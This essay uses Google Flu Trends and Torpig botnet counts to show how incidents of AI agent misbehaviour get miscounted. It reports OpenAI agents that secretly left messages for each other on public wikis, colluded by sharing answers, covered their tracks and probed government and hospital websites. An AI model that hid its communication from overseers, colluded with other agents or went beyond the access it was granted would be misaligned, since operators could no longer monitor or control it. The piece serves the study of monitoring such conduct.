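In November 2008 Google began estimating flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers had compared the 50 million most common searches with weekly CDC figures on visits to doctors for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they are popular in winter, and Google had to remove searches about high school basketball.

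*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's flu estimates with ten seasons of medical data. The first version of the model almost completely missed the spring wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Google revised the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version put flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits at the peak, when the real figure was 6.1%.

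Google's estimates could rise and fall with the medical data and still get the level badly wrong. In New York City that winter, the two series had an R² of 0.94, where 1 means they move together perfectly, yet Google put the city's peak at 12.7% and hospitals recorded 5.9%. Anyone who validates a test for agents only by checking that two curves rise and fall together could make the same mistake.

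Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier main cause of the overestimates than alarming news coverage, the popular explanation. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead someone with a cold to search for flu. News coverage may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu, but it can't be the main cause, because Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, more than a year before the winter of 2012–13. Olson and colleagues also suspect changes in search behaviour, along with differences between epidemics in season and in the ages affected.

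Counts of agent misbehaviour based on social media posts, such as Shaffer Shane and colleagues' count of scheming incidents reported on X, have the same weakness. If a chatbot app added a button for posting conversations to X, reports could double in a month even if the chatbot's behaviour stayed the same.

People noticed Google's error only because the CDC was still collecting reports from doctors. Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's live estimates. Nobody has an equivalent series of confirmed cases for AI agents, so an indicator could run at double the true level for years without anyone noticing. A slow count confirmed by operators' records would be more useful than another fast indicator.

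### Addresses, machines and owners

Torpig was a program that stole passwords and bank details from the computers it infected. These computers formed a botnet, a network of machines controlled by criminals. Each machine regularly contacted a server whose web address it calculated from the date. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues worked out the calculation and registered some of the addresses before the criminals did, as they describe in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009). For ten days in early 2009, the infected machines reported to the researchers.

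During that time, 1,247,642 different internet addresses contacted the researchers' server, but only about 182,800 machines were infected. The researchers told the machines apart using an identifier that each one sent, based on its hard disk. Because the identifiers were not quite unique, they also compared details such as the operating system and language settings. They then removed 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers studying Torpig.

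Addresses outnumbered machines by almost seven to one because internet providers often give a customer a new address. One machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Counting addresses also missed some machines, because computers in the same office or home often share an address. One group of 9,336 machines shared 2,753 addresses.

The wrong unit also changed which country appeared to be worst affected.

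| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |

Counting addresses distorted growth even more. More than three quarters of the machines had contacted the server within the first 48 hours, but new addresses kept arriving at about 4,690 an hour, so a chart of the running total would have looked like an epidemic spreading at a steady pace. The researchers put real new infections at 49,294 over the ten days, a figure they couldn't have got from the address count.

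The hourly number of addresses was a good estimate of how many machines were online at a given time (about 49,000 on average), but not of how many had ever been infected. Machines contacted the server every 20 minutes, which left little time for an address to change, and the hourly count was within about 1.3% of the number of machines.

An agent that starts a fresh sandbox for each task may use a new address each time, as the German machines did. Agents that share one proxy may look like a single visitor. A monitor who sees only addresses would need to know how an operator runs its agents before estimating their number from the address count.

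Accounts can be an even worse unit to count, because one person can create as many as a site allows. On Moltbook, Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and Desmarais reports that the site set no limit on how many agents one person could add. By 12 February, the number of registered agents had passed 2.6 million, an increase of more than 70% in under two weeks. A few people with scripts could have registered most of the new accounts. Without a later count of owners, nobody can tell whether more people were running agents.

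The 3,700 names on DSEwiki raise the same problem. The wiki is only one case of a company losing track of its agents, because one company ran all of them. Each run counts as a trial when measuring how readily an agent breaks its rules, but that measurement also requires the number of runs that never touched the wiki, which OpenAI has not published. The runs were also not independent, because the agents shared answers.

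The choice between counting incidents and counting agents can determine whether a trend appears. Suppose ten companies each report one incident involving one agent in the first year. In the second year they report ten incidents again, but one involves 3,700 agents. The number of incidents is unchanged, while the number of agents has risen about 370-fold. Publishing both figures would at least show readers that a single operator caused the increase.

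### One program under several names

Antivirus companies often analyse the same malware separately and choose their own names for it. Torpig also went by Sinowal and Anserin, and some companies called the Conficker worm Downadup or Kido. An analyst who combined several companies' lists by name would count the same program two or three times.

One name can also cover several operators. Machines infected with Torpig labelled their reports with one of 12 codes, such as "mentat" and "gnh5", although the versions of the malware behaved alike. Stone-Gross and colleagues think the codes probably identified different customers who paid for the stolen data. If so, a list with a single entry for Torpig would count up to a dozen criminal groups as one.

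Agent incidents have no standard names yet. The same activity appears under the names German wiki, DSEwiki, ProWiki (the site that hosts DSEwiki) and collusion.wiki (the researchers' own website). Someone merging incident databases should match entries by site, date and quoted text instead of by title.

### The search for more sites

The report that used server records to trace the DSEwiki posts to OpenAI came out on 4 September 2026. Volunteers were sharing more sites within hours. Satter and Seetharaman write in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that by 9 September, Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, whose totals differed. Reuters could not verify every claim.

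| Source of the count | Sites | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer | At least 10 | Sites where agents had left information |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
| Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI | 18 | Undisclosed sites that agents used between May and July |
| Sydney Von Arx's group | 23 | Unreported sites with credible signs of agents |
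| Asymmetric Security, 1 October | 55 | Further government and other sites that agents had probed |

Even one group's count depended on when someone asked and what counted as a find. Axios reported that the researchers behind the original report had added 10 sites to it, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives at least 12. Von Arx's figure of 23 came out the same week.

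The lists also count each site once, although the amount of agent activity varies greatly between sites. Nolan reports that agents made close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, but requested a single Vanderbilt University web address tens of thousands of times. Those requests wrote the agents' messages into a public log. Axios notes that most of the Swarmchasers' finds were a handful of posts, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company.

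Many investigators looked for text, usernames or obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa, that also appeared on DSEwiki. An exact match on an odd string is fairly strong evidence, but someone could have copied it after the DSEwiki data became public. A timestamp in the site's own records showing that it was posted earlier would rule that out. A match on the topic alone is much weaker evidence.

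This kind of search also finds only agents that resemble those already known. If another company's agents were leaving notes about shipping prices in a different format, a search for Iowa cancer statistics would miss them. Some traces have also disappeared. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, DSEwiki saves all edits over 64 characters, while Fractal, another site the agents used, saves all those over 100. An 80-character note might therefore survive on DSEwiki but not on Fractal.

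Adding up the lists would be a mistake, because most of the groups that Reuters reviewed had found the same core set of sites. Epidemiologists use overlap between lists to estimate how many cases both have missed, a method called capture-recapture:

estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists

The published reports don't say how many sites Yoon's list of 18 and Von Arx's list of 23 have in common. A hypothetical overlap of 15 would give an estimated total of about 28, and an overlap of 6 would give 69. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but these investigators were largely following the same clues, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Wrong finds on either list push the estimate up.

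The most recent tally is Asymmetric Security's 55 sites. *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the security company identified them in a 48-hour investigation using only public data. It says OpenAI's agents probed the sites, including those of the CDC and the Mayo Clinic, between March and September. Probing a site for data is different from using it as a message board, so these 55 can't simply be added to the earlier totals.

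These searches show that a good deal of agent activity in public records had gone unnoticed. If two days of work can find dozens of sites, the incidents known before September were a poor guide to how many had occurred. The number still hidden is unknown. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

The searches can't show that agent activity was growing, because hardly anyone was looking before late August. If agents had left messages on 100 sites every month since the spring, the number of known sites would still have been almost zero in August and dozens in September. The surge of discoveries also came more than two months after the agents had largely stopped posting on DSEwiki. Discoveries will fall when volunteers lose interest, even if the agents remain just as active.

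Further searching can also change when a trend appears to have started. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 23 September 2026) reported about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The scans ran from November 2025 to September 2026 on urlquery.net, a service that opens submitted links and records what happens. The researchers are confident that agents were active by 6 March 2026, at least two months before the previously known incidents, but are less sure that agents made the earlier scans.

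Moving the date of the first case by two months can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Suppose an analyst dates the first case to early May and counts 64 cases by early July. That is six doublings in two months, or one about every ten days. If the first case was instead in early March, the doubling time is about twenty days.

The urlquery scans measure growth better than the lists of sites do, because a single service recorded them throughout and researchers can apply the same test to every month. But they cover only one tool, so if agents discovered it in March, activity would appear to start then, even if they had been using something else before. A few large runs, such as those on 25–26 May and 20–21 June, could also dominate the total. A stronger design would follow a fixed set of several hundred wikis, link shorteners and text-storage sites that keep complete logs, and search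 all of them the same way every month, including the months before anyone knew what to look for.
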